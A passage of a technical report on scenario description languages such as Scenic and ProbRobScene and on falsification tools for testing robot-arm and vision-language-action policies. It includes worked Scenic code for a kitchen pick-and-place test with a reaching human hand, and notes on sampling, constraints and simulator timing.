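# Scenario Description Languages and Falsification Tools for Robot Manipulation

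## What scenario languages and falsifiers do, and why robot arms are a hard case

A scenario description language is a programming language for describing the situations in which a robot, car or aircraft has to work. A program in such a language, called a scenario program, describes a range of situations and how probable they are. For example, a mug may be anywhere on the left half of a table, a lamp may be bright or dim, and a person may reach for something. A scene is a single draw from that range, a concrete arrangement of robot, objects, people, lighting and cameras at the start of a test. A falsifier is a program that searches the range for a scene that leads the robot to break a stated requirement. That scene and the run that follows from it are together called a counterexample.

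Scenario languages and falsifiers were developed for testing control systems, cars and aircraft. They appeal to people who work with robot arms because the usual alternative is manual. *ProbRobScene* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2020) describes a tester who places the robot, table and trays in a simulator by hand, runs the controller, then moves things about to see whether it still works. Innes and Ramamoorthy would prefer something like QuickCheck, a testing tool for the programming language Haskell. Given the permitted inputs of a function and a condition on the result, QuickCheck tries 100 random inputs and reports how many pass.

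### The test loop

In a hypothetical test, a robot arm fixed to a kitchen table has to pick up a mug and put it on a tray. A kettle on the table is sometimes in the way. A person sitting opposite reaches across at some point, perhaps for the kettle. The tester wants the arm to put the mug on the tray within 30 seconds and never come within 5 cm of the person's hand. These numbers are only illustrative. The test evaluates the policy, the controller that turns observations such as camera images and joint angles into movements of the arm.

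The test then goes round in a loop:

1. The scenario program yields a scene. The mug stands near the far edge with its handle turned away, the kettle is just in front of it, and the hand will start to move after four seconds.
2. A simulator, which computes the physics and draws what the robot's cameras would show, runs the policy in that scene. One such run is a rollout.
3. A monitor, a piece of code that checks the recorded run, scores it against the requirement. If the arm came no closer to the hand than 7 cm, it kept the 5 cm rule with 2 cm to spare. If it came as close as 3 cm, the score is minus 2 cm.
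4. A search method uses the scores so far to pick the next scene, and the loop begins again. It stops when a counterexample turns up, or when the tester has spent the search budget, the number of rollouts he or she can afford.

The graded score, formally called the robustness value, lets the search use earlier runs to choose the next test rather than choosing at random. If a run clears the hand by half a centimetre, it makes sense to try a slightly earlier reach or a mug slightly further left. A plain pass would not show how close the run came to failing, so the search would have no basis for choosing those changes.

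*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) implements this loop as a software toolkit. In one of its driving tests, a simulated car had to steer round a broken-down car and some traffic cones, keeping a minimum distance from the cones. The falsifier could alter the position and orientation of every object, the colour of the broken-down car, and the speed and reaction time of the car under test. It found that the neural network failed to detect the cones when the broken-down car behind them was orange, so the car under test changed lanes too late and crashed. An engineer can understand and act on this result because the search ran over a short list of meaningful features, such as colour and position, rather than individual pixels.

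*Scenic for ROS* (Torfah, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a set of slides for a robotics conference, describes a simulation in which Spot, a four-legged robot, has to pick up a box from a bed while a person reaches into the same area. Spot must take the box without coming close to hitting the person, then carry it to the living room. In some runs it never reached the living room because its navigation software could not plan a path. The person's hand played no part in these failures, and it is fairly typical for a test designed around one weakness to expose a different one.

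### Where the tools came from

Falsifiers are older than scenario languages. Breach, a toolbox that Alexandre Donzé published in 2010, could compute how well a recorded signal met a requirement written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. *S-TaLiRo*, published by Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues in 2011, presented a toolbox that used such measurements to search for violations in models built in Simulink, a graphical program in which many engineers design control software. A sampler proposed an input, Simulink ran the model, an analyser computed the robustness value, and the sampler used that value to choose the next input. The toolbox was demonstrated on a model of a building with ten heated rooms, which started at temperatures between 17 and 18 and were subject to an outside input that varied over time. Each room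 had a minimum allowed temperature, between 13 and 14.5. The tool found starting temperatures and an input that made one room fall below its minimum, with a robustness value of −0.429. Annapureddy and colleagues noted that Breach could not yet falsify arbitrary Simulink models, but Verimag, the laboratory that hosts Breach, now lists falsification among its uses.

A few numbers can describe a heated building, so it doesn't need a special language. A street is harder to describe. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scenic* that if a dozen cars are placed uniformly at random, most will face sideways or backwards and some will overlap. With Scenic, which first appeared as a Berkeley technical report in April 2018, a tester can specify bumper-to-bumper traffic in about 20 lines and then sample as many different traffic jams as needed. It was first used to make images, rendered in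 the video game Grand Theft Auto V, for testing and retraining a network that detects cars.

VerifAI combined the two lines of work in 2019, using Scenic to describe scenes and temporal-logic falsification to search them. *Scenic* (2020), a longer account of the language by Fremont, Kim and colleagues, added behaviour over time, so that a parked car could pull out as the test car approached. It also reported trials on a Boeing aircraft navigation system and the Apollo self-driving software. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) then added full support for these moving agents to the toolkit. In the Boeing case, researchers repaired failures as well as finding them. The system had to keep a taxiing plane within 1.5 m of the runway's centreline, and Torfah and colleagues report that retraining it on a new, equally large set of images cut violations from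 45% of runs to 17%.

Scenario languages for manipulation, the handling of objects by a robot arm, came late. ProbRobScene, from November 2020, was probably the first. Scenic still could not arrange objects in three dimensions when *GzScenic* (2021) adapted it to the robot simulator Gazebo. *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023) added that ability.

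### From the road to the kitchen table

Earlier versions of Scenic treated objects as rectangles with headings, and any overlap between them as a collision. This approximation works well enough for cars on a road. But Vin and colleagues explain that it kept the language from placing a robot vacuum cleaner under a table or tucking in a chair, because the two objects' rectangles overlapped and Scenic rejected the scene. Such arrangements are common on a kitchen table, where a hand passes above a mug, a spoon stands in it, and a kettle's spout hangs over the rim of a tray. The earlier versions also ignored objects that block the view, so a program could treat a mug as visible when the kettle hid it from the camera. This is a serious error if the policy works from camera images.

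Once Scenic could represent exact shapes, Vin and colleagues tested a robot vacuum in a furnished room with between 0 and 16 toys on the floor. The vacuum had to clean at least a third of the room in five minutes. They ran 25 simulations for each number of toys, and the average robustness value fell clearly as the number of toys increased. With 16 toys, 44% of runs failed the requirement. Random sampling from a scenario program was enough to find these failures, without any guided search.

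Contact is harder to model than geometry. In most driving tests, touching something is the failure, so the simulator does not need to model contact accurately. An arm has to touch the mug to do its job, and whether the grip holds depends on shapes, weights and friction. In five of the 100 scenes that Innes and Ramamoorthy sampled in 2020, the cube to be moved lay against a corner of its tray and the gripper could not grip it properly. Some properties that matter, such as weight, are also invisible. *Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2021) varied only the weight of the cube, from 20 to 70 grams, in a pick-and-place test.

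An arm's build also affects where it fails. When the same two researchers had a seven-jointed arm reach for a cube on a table, it failed near the table's edges, as expected, but also in a small zone close to its base, where it could not bend far enough without hitting itself or exceeding its joint limits. Torfah and colleagues found that, for an arm trained to reach a target past an obstacle, the hardest targets lay just beyond the obstacle. A tester who assumes that objects simply get harder to reach with distance will therefore miss some failures, and the difficult positions change when an obstacle moves.

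Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a learned policy that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot actions. Examples include OpenVLA, π0 and GR00T. Testing such a policy means varying the instruction as well as the scene, since "put the mug on the tray" and "clear that cup away" may lead to different movements on the same table. The range of objects is also wider than in driving. Cars and pedestrians can cover much of what a driving scenario needs, while *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) used seven objects for a single picking task, including an eggplant, a spoon and a sponge. This makes searching harder, because a search can move a mug one centimetre to the left and check whether the score improves, but it cannot make a similarly small change to the type of object.

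VLA models also behave differently on repeated runs. Many of them produce each movement by starting from random noise and refining it, so the same policy in the same scene can succeed once and fail the next time. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an experiment with GR00T-N1.5 that repeated the whole evaluation ten times on fixed scenes. More runs made the average steadier, but the model's randomness still moved the success rate by about 2–3%. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) describes a study of how often another attempt at the same scene succeeds. The study covers 24 simulated household tasks with 30 fixed scenes each. It runs every scene 16 times, changing only the policy's random seed, for a total of 11,520 runs.

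This is a problem for falsifiers because the older tools were designed for scenes that each have a single score. With a VLA model, the score for the same scene varies between runs, so one failed run in the kitchen may come from a scene where the policy always fails or from one where it fails once in twenty runs. Distinguishing the two requires repeated rollouts, which leaves fewer for the search for new scenes.

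### What a falsifier offers that a proof or a benchmark does not

Formal verification tries to prove that the system meets its requirement in every possible run, while falsification looks for a single run in which it does not. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) remark in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that the two problems differ logically only by a negation, yet falsification is much easier in practice and needs fewer assumptions about the robot and its surroundings. An unsuccessful search, however, guarantees nothing. Even if 10,000 rollouts turn up no scene in which the arm comes too close to the hand, such a scene may still exist.

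A proof of safety would be better than testing, but none is available for a VLA model that handles crockery using camera images. Some verification methods compute every state the robot could reach and check that none is unsafe. They need an accurate mathematical model of the robot and its world, and Manganaris and colleagues find that researchers have mostly made them work on small simulated problems, such as simplified cars and quadrotors, which are far simpler than the crockery task. Testing every possible scene is also impractical. Suppose the kitchen scenario has seven quantities: the mug's x and y position and its rotation, the same three for the kettle, and the moment when the hand moves. Trying just ten values of each would require ten million scenes. At 30 seconds each, they would take nine and a half years to run one after another at normal speed.

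*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines three problems for testing a system without access to its internals. Here x is everything the test can vary, p(x) is how likely x is in real use, f(x) is the resulting run, and ψ is the set of runs that meet the requirement. Falsification looks for any x with f(x) ∉ ψ. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing x with the highest p(x). Failure probability estimation computes the chance that f(x) ∉ ψ when x follows p. These definitions assume that x determines the run, so for a VLA model x must also include the policy's random seed.

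Most published results on VLA models come from fixed benchmarks such as LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) runs each LIBERO task from the benchmark's fixed set of 50 starting states. *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which runs four suites of ten tasks, with 50 rollouts per task, and averages the results over all 2,000 rollouts. Because every policy faces the same tasks, the average is useful for ranking policies, but it is a poor guide to where a policy fails. A score of 95% leaves 100 failed rollouts, which could be two or three in every task or every rollout in two tasks that the robot never completes. Fifty starting states can also miss rare failures. If a policy fails in one scene out of a thousand, 50 scenes drawn at random will include no failures about 95% of the time.

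Kanwal and colleagues measured how much the choice of scenes matters. They tested four VLA models on the simple task of grasping and lifting an object, and compared baseline methods of choosing scenes with a search that learns from earlier runs where failures are likely. GR00T-N1.6 succeeded 64.4% of the time on one baseline's scenes and 34.7% of the time on scenes chosen by the search. The lower figure is good evidence that the policy's failures cluster, since otherwise the search could not have learned where to find them. But it doesn't show how often the robot would fail in use, because the search is designed to select scenes where failure is likely. Estimating the failure rate in a real kitchen requires sampling scenes as often as they occur there, which takes a scenario program whose probabilities someone has checked against real kitchens.

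## Writing the scenes as a program

A scenario program encodes a tester's assumptions about a kitchen, such as where a mug stands, how close a kettle may be to it, and how often something hides it from the camera. Colleagues can then read and challenge those assumptions. The program also limits the search, because a falsifier can only find failures in scenes the program can produce.

### The parts of a Scenic program

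The program below describes the kitchen test in the syntax of Scenic 3. The sizes are illustrative, and plain cylinders stand in for the mug and the kettle. It leaves out the arm and the person's hand, which depend on the link to a simulator. (Scenic's link to the arm simulator RoboSuite was an early prototype when Mandi (2025), in *Robot Manipulation with Scenic-RoboSuite*, described it.)

```
# Distances in metres, z points up
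class Mug:
    shape: CylinderShape()
    width: 0.08
    length: 0.08
    height: 0.10
    mass: Range(0.2, 0.5)            # kg, drawn afresh for each mug

class Kettle:
    shape: CylinderShape()
    width: 0.16
    length: 0.16
    height: 0.22

table = new Object at (0, 0, 0.375),
    with width 1.6, with length 0.7, with height 0.75
tray = new Object at (0.58, 0), on table,
    with width 0.3, with length 0.2, with height 0.02

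# Mug and kettle centres may fall anywhere in this 1.0 by 0.5 area
area = RectangularRegion((-0.2, 0, 0), 0, 1.0, 0.5)
kettleSpot = new Point in area
mugSpot = new Point in area

kettle = new Kettle at kettleSpot, on table
mug = new Mug at mugSpot, on table
camera = new Point at (-0.2, -0.8, 1.6)

param lamp = Range(0.3, 1.0)         # brightness
param reachStart = Range(1, 6)       # seconds until the hand moves

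require (distance from mugSpot to kettleSpot) < 0.15    # hard
require[0.8] camera can see mug                         # soft
```

A class lists the properties of a kind of object and their default values, and `new` creates an object of that class. Any property the tester does not set keeps its default. According to Scenic's *Syntax Guide*, a plain object has a default width, length and height of 1, so a tester who forgets to set a mug's dimensions gets a mug one metre tall. Scenic has no built-in `mass` property, but testers can define their own properties, and the code that connects Scenic to a simulator can use them.

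`Range(0.2, 0.5)` draws a number uniformly between the two limits. Scenic can also choose from a list, with or without weights, or draw from a normal distribution, which can be cut off at given limits. Random values can appear almost anywhere, but according to Scenic's tutorial, `if` statements and `for` loops that lay out a scene cannot depend on them. This restriction makes sampling faster, but it also means that a tester can't simply loop over a random number of mugs, and Vin and colleagues wrote a separate variant of their vacuum-cleaner program for each number of toys.

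Scene grammars handle a varying number of objects more naturally. In *Generative Modeling of Environments with Scene Grammars and Variational Inference*, Izatt and Tedrake describe a grammar in which a table can have a place setting on any of its four sides, each with any subset of eight items, such as a cup or a fork on the left. They then fit the probabilities to example scenes, whereas in Scenic the tester has to supply them.

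Phrases such as `on table` and `at kettleSpot` are specifiers, which set an object's properties, often in relation to something else. In `new Mug left of kettle by 0.05, facing toward kettle`, Scenic needs the mug's width to work out where its centre goes, and the mug's position to work out which way to turn it. Scenic builds a graph of these dependencies to determine the evaluation order, so the tester can write the specifiers in any order. According to Scenic's *Specifiers Reference*, `left of kettle by 0.05` leaves 5 cm between the two objects' bounding boxes, the smallest boxes that enclose them. If two specifiers of equal priority set the same property, or the dependencies are circular, Scenic reports an error.

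The specifier `on` is an exception because it can adjust a position that another specifier has already set. In the kitchen program, `at mugSpot` picks a point on the floor plan, and `on table` then lifts the mug to the tabletop above that point.

The `require` lines come last. A hard requirement must hold in every scene, while a soft one such as `require[0.8]` must hold with a probability of at least 0.8. Scenic automatically requires that objects do not intersect and that they lie inside the workspace, if the tester defines one. The mug's radius is 4 cm and the kettle's is 8 cm, so the rule against intersection already keeps their centres more than 12 cm apart.

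### How the program becomes a distribution

Suppose Scenic ran the program and ignored the requirements. Call the probability density of getting scene s in this way q(s). Let R be the set of scenes that meet all the hard requirements, and q(R) the share of draws that land in it. The program then defines the distribution

p(s) = q(s) / q(R) for s in R, and p(s) = 0 for every other scene.

In an example from Fremont and colleagues, x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the program requires x > 0.5, so x becomes uniform between 0.5 and 1. The requirement removes the lower half of the range without changing the relative odds of the remaining values.

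Scenic produces such scenes by rejection sampling. It draws a value for every random quantity and checks the requirements. If any requirement fails, it discards the scene and starts again. This is slow when few draws pass, but it works for any requirement that a computer can check, and the accepted scenes follow the distribution p exactly.

Scenic's *Scene Generation* describes an extra step for soft requirements. Before drawing a scene, Scenic randomly selects whether to enforce the requirement, and it keeps that setting until a scene passes. If the mug would be visible to the camera in a fraction a of scenes without the requirement, `require[0.8]` makes it visible in 0.8 + 0.2a of them. If a is 0.6, that is 92%. The 0.8 is therefore a minimum, and a tester who wrote it to hide the mug in a fifth of the scenes would get a hidden mug in only 8%.

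Scenic's decision about whether to apply the visibility check has to stay fixed until a scene is accepted. If Scenic decided again after every rejection, attempts without the check would pass more often and make up too large a share of the accepted scenes. With a = 0.1, the camera would see the mug in about 36% of scenes instead of 82%, well below the guaranteed 80%.

### What tight constraints cost

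In the kitchen program the mug's centre is uniform over 0.5 m². A draw passes only if that centre lies in a ring around the kettle's centre, more than 0.12 m and less than 0.15 m away. The ring has an area of

π(0.15² − 0.12²) ≈ 0.0254 m².

Ignoring the edges of the area, about 5.1% of draws pass, so a scene takes about 20 draws on average (1 divided by the pass rate). If the kettle can stand anywhere in the same rectangle, about a quarter of the ring falls outside the rectangle on average, which lowers the pass rate to 3.8% and raises the average to 26 draws.

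When constraints are independent, the chance that a draw satisfies all of them is the product of their individual chances. If the tester adds a jug and a sugar bowl that must stand as close together as the first pair, then a third such pair, each addition lowers the chance by the same factor. Scenic's `generate` function raises an error after 2,000 failed draws by default, so the table also shows how often that would happen. The table's figures don't account for edges or collisions between pairs.

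| Pairs that must stand close | Draws that pass | Average draws per scene | Calls that end in an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 20 | almost none |
| 2 | 0.26% | 386 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.013% | about 7,600 | 77% |

A rejected draw never reaches the simulator, so it takes far less time than a rollout. Fremont and colleagues found that all the reasonable scenarios they tried needed at most several hundred draws and produced a scene within a few seconds. At that speed, drawing a scene with two close pairs takes an acceptable amount of time compared with a 30-second rollout. With three pairs, drawing the scene would take longer than running the robot in it, and most calls would fail at the default limit.

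Scenic reduces the waste by pruning impossible positions before sampling starts. Suppose a kettle has to fit entirely on a tabletop of 1.6 m by 0.7 m, so its centre must be at least 8 cm from the edge. Scenic can then sample the centre from a smaller region of 1.44 m by 0.54 m, which avoids about 31% of the draws. Pruning does not change the final distribution, because it only removes scenes that would fail anyway. In Fremont and colleagues' experiments, it cut the number of draws by a factor of three or more in some cases.

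Those scenarios were about roads, however, and pruning helps less in a kitchen. Scenic's documentation lists two pruning techniques in the current version, the containment rule just described and one that uses the directions objects face along a road or a similar field of directions. Neither uses the requirement that the mug be near the kettle, so the tester has to handle that constraint in the program.

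The remedy is to draw the mug's position from the ring directly. Pick an angle uniformly from 0 to 360 degrees and a number u uniformly from 0 to 1, then place the mug's centre at a distance

r = √(0.12² + u(0.15² − 0.12²))

from the kettle's centre. Every draw now satisfies both distance limits. The square root corrects for the fact that the outer part of a ring has more area than the inner part. Had the tester drawn r itself uniformly, mugs would be 25% denser at the inner edge than at the outer one.

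Scenic can also express the ring as a region. Scenic allows a circular region to have a random centre, so the ring can follow the kettle, and Scenic's regions have a `difference` operation that cuts out the inner circle. The original `mugSpot` line and the distance requirement then give way to these:

```
ring = CircularRegion(kettleSpot, 0.15).difference(
           CircularRegion(kettleSpot, 0.12))
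mugSpot = new Point in ring
require mugSpot in area
```

The last line checks for the edges. About three in four sampled positions now pass this check, up from one in 26.

How a tester handles the edges of the area also changes how often each scene is sampled. If Scenic rejects the whole scene when the mug lands outside the area, a scene with the kettle in a corner is kept only a quarter as often as one with the kettle in the middle, because only a quarter of the ring around the kettle fits. The original program had the same effect, though its text doesn't mention corners. Clipping the ring to the area avoids rejection and makes every kettle position equally likely. The same arm will then show a higher failure rate if it has trouble with corners, even though the two programs look almost alike.

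*Sceniris* (Shang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) takes the clipping approach. Its generator turns a relation such as "at most 15 cm from the kettle" into a polygon, intersects it with the table surface and picks points from the result. For "at most", the polygon is a disc with no hole for the kettle, so the generator still has to reject mugs that overlap the kettle. In the kitchen example, it would accept 36% of draws, or need about three draws per scene.

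Sceniris also checks collisions for many scenes at once on a graphics processor. After loading its models, it produced a batch of 16,384 scenes, each with an apple, a banana and a cabinet, in 2.52 seconds. Shang and colleagues ran an older tool in ten parallel processes, and it took 39 seconds to produce 64 scenes. In a stress test of 524,288 Sceniris scenes, however, collisions made 113,820 (22%) invalid. The speed is most useful for producing training data by the million, and makes little difference to falsification when each rollout takes half a minute.

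### Scenes in three dimensions

Scenic 3.0 replaced headings on a flat map with full orientations. An object has a yaw (a turn about the vertical axis), a pitch and a roll, measured relative to a parent orientation, which can come from another object. A spoon placed on a sloping drying rack therefore lies along the slope, and the tester can turn it over by adding `with roll 180 deg`. Vin and colleagues also had to change the meaning of `on`. In the flat version, `on` put an object's centre at a point in a region, which in three dimensions would sink the lower half of a mug into the table. Each object now has a base point, by default the centre of the bottom face of its bounding box, and `on` places that point on the surface.

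Scenic 3.0 checks collisions and containment using an object's actual shape, which a tester can load from a file as a mesh, a surface made of small triangles. Exact checks on meshes are slow, so Scenic first tries faster tests that settle the easy cases. Vin and colleagues report that these tests make sampling 10 to 1,000 times faster.

To check visibility, Scenic 3.0 traces rays from the viewpoint and tests whether any reach the object before something else blocks them. One visible part is enough for `can see`, so the soft requirement in the kitchen program can hold when only the rim of the mug shows above the kettle. A policy may not recognise the mug from its rim, so a tester who wants a clear view needs a stricter condition. According to Scenic's release notes, earlier versions required every object to be visible from the main object's viewpoint unless the tester turned the rule off.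 Version 3.0 allows hidden objects by default, which is useful for testing a policy that works from camera images.

Distances also include height now, so the kitchen program measures between two points on the floor plan. With `distance from mug to kettle`, Scenic would measure between the objects' centres, and the kettle's centre is 6 cm higher than the mug's. A limit of 15 cm would then allow only 13.7 cm along the table, and 44% of the intended ring would be lost without an error message.

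### Relations as geometry in ProbRobScene

ProbRobScene borrowed Scenic's syntax in 2020 but replaced most of the rejection sampling by first computing the region the constraints permit and then sampling from it. Innes and Ramamoorthy observed that rejection sampling often works well in two dimensions, but that in three dimensions a few constraints can leave only a tiny fraction of the space.

The program represents each positional relation as a shape. "Ahead of the table" is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a plane. "On the table" is the rectangle formed by its top. A convex shape with flat sides, one without dents or holes, is an intersection of half-spaces, so a computer can store it as the set of points x for which Ax ≤ b, with one row of the matrix A for each side. A tester can give one object several positional relations, which Scenic did not allow at the time, because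 the program can combine their inequalities into one list.

To keep an object completely inside a region, ProbRobScene shrinks the area where the object's centre can go, using a method called erosion. For each side i, it reduces the limit bᵢ by the farthest distance the object extends from its centre in that direction. For example, suppose a mug with a radius of 4 cm must fit inside a tray of 30 by 20 cm. With the origin at the tray's centre, the right-hand limit is x = 15 cm, so the mug's centre can go up to x = 11 cm. Doing the same for all four sides leaves a rectangle of 22 by 12 cm for the mug's centre.

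ProbRobScene then picks points from the region with hit-and-run sampling. It starts at a point in the region, draws a line through it in a random direction, finds the two points where the line meets the region's sides, and moves to a random point between those two points. Every step stays inside the region, and after enough repetitions the point is uniformly distributed over it, whatever the region's proportions.

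Innes and Ramamoorthy tried this on a handover task with two robot arms on opposite sides of a table. The left arm had to pick up a cube from one tray and pass it to the right arm, which had to put it on another tray. They sampled 100 scenes with plain rejection sampling and 100 with ProbRobScene's sampler. Plain rejection sampling discarded an average of 212.85 attempts per valid scene: 107.95 because objects were in the wrong relative positions, 98.45 because objects collided, and 6.45 because an object stuck out of its container. ProbRobScene's sampler discarded none.

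ProbRobScene still has to reject a scene when two objects collide, because the free space around an object already on the table is not convex. The kitchen example has this problem because the ring around the kettle has a hole in the middle. ProbRobScene could represent the outer disc approximately, as a many-sided shape, but it would have to reject mug positions that overlap the kettle. The experiment had zero rejections partly because its layout gave the objects separate places to go.

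The scenes exposed several faults in a simple controller, which located the cube in an image from a ceiling camera, planned a path and followed it without checking again. It succeeded in 74 of the 100 scenes. In 13 it misjudged where the cube was, because part of the arm hid the cube or because the cube was partly outside the picture. In another 8 it found no path, since the cube was too far from the gripper or too close to the arm's base. In the remaining 5 it gripped the cube poorly. Although the program varied only the layout, these results are useful because each type of fault suggests a different repair. The overall failure rate of 26% is less informative, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 35% and it applies only to the mixture of scenes that Innes and Ramamoorthy chose to describe.

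### Choosing ranges and catching mistakes

The most serious mistake is to set a range too narrow to contain the failure. If the hand in the kitchen program always starts to move between one and six seconds into the run, and the arm only gets too close when it carries the mug back at nine seconds, no search method will find the problem. Testers can easily make this mistake by copying ranges from the policy's training data. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared four vision-language-action models from different laboratories and found that they did worse in environments outside their training data. A scenario program that stays close to the training data will therefore miss some of the most likely failures. Some existing tools make this mistake more likely. Shang and colleagues list RoboTwin 2.0 and GenSim2, which generate robot simulations, among the systems that move objects only within a small range.

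Ranges can also be so wide that failures mean little. Some of the 13 perception faults in the handover test came from cubes partly outside the camera's picture. Those faults matter if the cube could end up there in use, because someone should then move the camera, but not if a fixture always holds the cube in view. A falsifier makes the problem worse because it keeps returning to an easy failure at the edge of the range. Before the search begins, it helps to look at a few extreme scenes and check whether the robot should have to handle them.

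Reachability raises the same question. Sceniris can discard any scene in which the arm cannot reach a chosen object, and each check takes about 0.0001 seconds. This makes sense for training data, because a policy learns nothing from an impossible task. In a safety test, it may remove scenes worth testing, because an arm that stretches towards a mug it cannot reach may still pass close to someone's hand.

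A tester who does not know how much variation to allow can start with a single scene, perhaps one in which the robot has already failed, and vary it. Scenic's `mutate` statement adds normally distributed noise to an object's position and orientation. Fremont and colleagues used this kind of variation to debug a car detector. They wrote a program that reproduced one misclassified image, then changed some features while keeping others fixed until they found which features caused the error.

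The default noise is far too large for a tabletop. Its standard deviation is 1 m in both horizontal directions, so even a mug that starts in the middle of the kitchen table lands beyond the edge about five times in six. Writing `mutate mug by 0.02` reduces the standard deviation to 2 cm, but it also reduces the orientation noise from 5 degrees to 0.1 degrees. To change only the position noise, the tester can set the mug's `positionStdDev` property.

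Requirements can shift the distribution in ways that are hard to see in the code, as with the kettle that rarely stands in a corner. Fixing an object can do the same. Scenic's `conditionOn` function holds chosen objects in place while the rest vary, and its documentation warns that the function does not check whether the new distribution matches the old one. Plotting where the mug and kettle stand in a thousand sampled scenes is worth doing before the first rollout. `generate` also returns the number of draws it used for each scene, which shows how tight the constraints are.

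Finally, Scenic checks where objects are but not whether they will stay there. It places a mug about 0.1 mm above the table to avoid a false collision, and that small drop is harmless. But a mug balanced on the rim of a tray can pass every geometric check and tip over when the simulator applies gravity. Izatt and Tedrake corrected scenes after sampling. They found that rejection sampling needed too many draws, so they moved overlapping objects to the nearest arrangement without overlap. For shelves of mugs, they then ran a short physics simulation to let everything settle.

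Once the objects settle, the scene differs slightly from the one the program sampled, which matters for a falsifier that learns from earlier runs. If the mug rolls 10 cm before the arm moves, the search will link the result to the mug's sampled position instead of its position when the arm moved. The tester can avoid this by letting the objects settle, rechecking the requirements, and recording where the objects are when the robot starts.

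## Connecting the program to a simulated robot and to moving people

The kitchen program describes a table at the moment a test begins. Running the test requires an interface, which is code that builds each sampled scene in a simulator and keeps Scenic and the simulator synchronized while the arm and the hand move. Scenic's *Interfacing to New Simulators* divides this work between code that has Scenic generate scenes and run simulations and a library that describes the simulator's world, such as its robots and objects.

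### What the interface does at each time step

According to Scenic's programming reference, the interface needs functions to create an object in the simulator, advance the physics by a set time, and read back positions and other properties. Each action, such as closing a gripper, has its own code for calling the simulator.

Scenic's *Execution of Dynamic Scenarios* describes what happens at each time step. Scenic first checks the requirements that apply over time and saves any values the tester wants to record. It then chooses the actions of every agent (any object that can act) and passes them to the simulator. After the simulator advances one step, Scenic advances its own clock and reads the new state. A simulated person therefore reacts to the world as it was at the end of the previous step.

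The length of that step affects what a test can detect. The documentation of CARLA, a driving simulator, describes it as the interval at which Scenic interrupts the simulation, 0.1 seconds by default. Suppose a hand moving at 1 m per second passes the gripper and is closest to it, at 3 cm, halfway between two checks. At both checks the hand is 5 cm along its path from that closest point, so the measured distance is √(3² + 5²) ≈ 5.8 cm and the run passes the 5 cm rule. With a step of 0.02 seconds, the smallest measured distance would be at most √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2 cm, and the test would catch the violation. Physics engines usually work in much smaller steps than Scenic, so the interface could instead keep the long step and record the smallest distance between checks.

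Scenic's clock must also match the physics simulator's. If the interface advances the physics by only 0.05 seconds for each 0.1-second Scenic step, a hand that should move after four seconds of simulated physics moves after two, and the arm gets 15 seconds for a 30-second task.

### A hand that reaches across the table

In Scenic, a behaviour is a function that runs alongside the simulation and chooses an agent's actions. The code below adds the person's hand to the kitchen program. `Hand`, `MoveHandTo`, `HoldStill`, `gripper` and the hand's `gap` property are illustrative names for things the interface's library would have to supply.

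```
restSpot = (-0.2, 0.5, 0.9)

behavior Rest():
    while True:
        wait

behavior ReachAcross(start, goal):
    do Rest() for start seconds
    try:
        do MoveHandTo(goal)
    interrupt when (distance from self to gripper) < 0.25:
        take HoldStill()
    interrupt when (distance from self to gripper) < 0.18:
        abort
    do MoveHandTo(restSpot)

hand = new Hand at restSpot,
    with behavior ReachAcross(globalParameters.reachStart, kettle)

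record hand.gap as gap       # surface to surface, from the simulator
```

The hand rests until its start time and then moves towards the kettle. `take` issues an action and pauses the behaviour until the next time step, while `wait` only pauses it. The two `interrupt` clauses make the person attentive. If the gripper comes within 25 cm, the hand stops and then continues from the same point once the gripper has moved away. If the gripper comes within 18 cm, `abort` ends the reach and the hand goes back. Scenic's *Dynamic Scenarios* explains that later clauses take priority over earlier ones, so the hand withdraws even when it has already stopped. The limits are much larger than 5 cm because Scenic measures the distance between the centres of the hand and the gripper.

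An attentive person makes the test easier for the robot, and deleting the two clauses simulates a person who never looks up. Attentiveness can also cause a failure. If the arm stops for the hand 20 cm away, the hand stops too, and neither moves again before time runs out. The monitor will report that the mug never reached the tray, although the arm did nothing dangerous.

The start time is set in the scene so that a falsifier can search over it. Scenic draws any random value inside a behaviour while the simulation runs, not when it samples the scene. If the tester wrote `Range(1, 6)` inside `ReachAcross`, two runs of the same scene would have different start times, and a falsifier that chooses scenes could not control the timing. In a behaviour, unlike in a scene layout, `if` statements and loops can depend on random values.

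The most damaging mistake a tester can make here looks like good practice. It is tempting to write the safety rule as

```
require always hand.gap > 0.05
```

But Scenic rejects any run that breaks a `require` condition and samples another, so this line would discard every counterexample and leave only runs in which the arm looks safe. The program should record the distance instead, as in the last line of the longer example, and leave scoring to a separate step.

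Scenic's monitors work in the same way, although this report has so far used "monitor" to mean code that scores a finished run. Scenic's *Statements Reference* defines a monitor as a function that runs in parallel with the simulation, belongs to no object and takes no actions. A monitor can keep a count from one step to the next, so it can end the run once a condition such as "the mug has rested on the tray for ten steps" is met. It can also reject runs that weren't a fair test, for example because the hand knocked the mug to the floor before the arm had moved. Since version 3.0, Scenic enforces a monitor only if the program also contains a `require monitor` line, so the monitor's checks are not applied if that line is missing.

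### Tests in Webots, Gazebo and Habitat

In September 2025, Scenic's *Supported Simulators* page listed one general-purpose robot simulator, Webots, alongside several for cars and one for aircraft. Vin and colleagues used Webots to test a robot vacuum. Their test is the best documented of the Scenic team's robot cases, and its code is in Scenic's public repository. The robot was an iRobot Create running its default controller. Each room had a dining table of varying size, with three chairs tucked in and a fourth lying on the floor, and a couch and coffee table with gaps about as wide as the robot. Small boxes, cylinders, cones and spheres represented toys scattered around the room, and Scenic's `mutate` statement shifted the furniture slightly.

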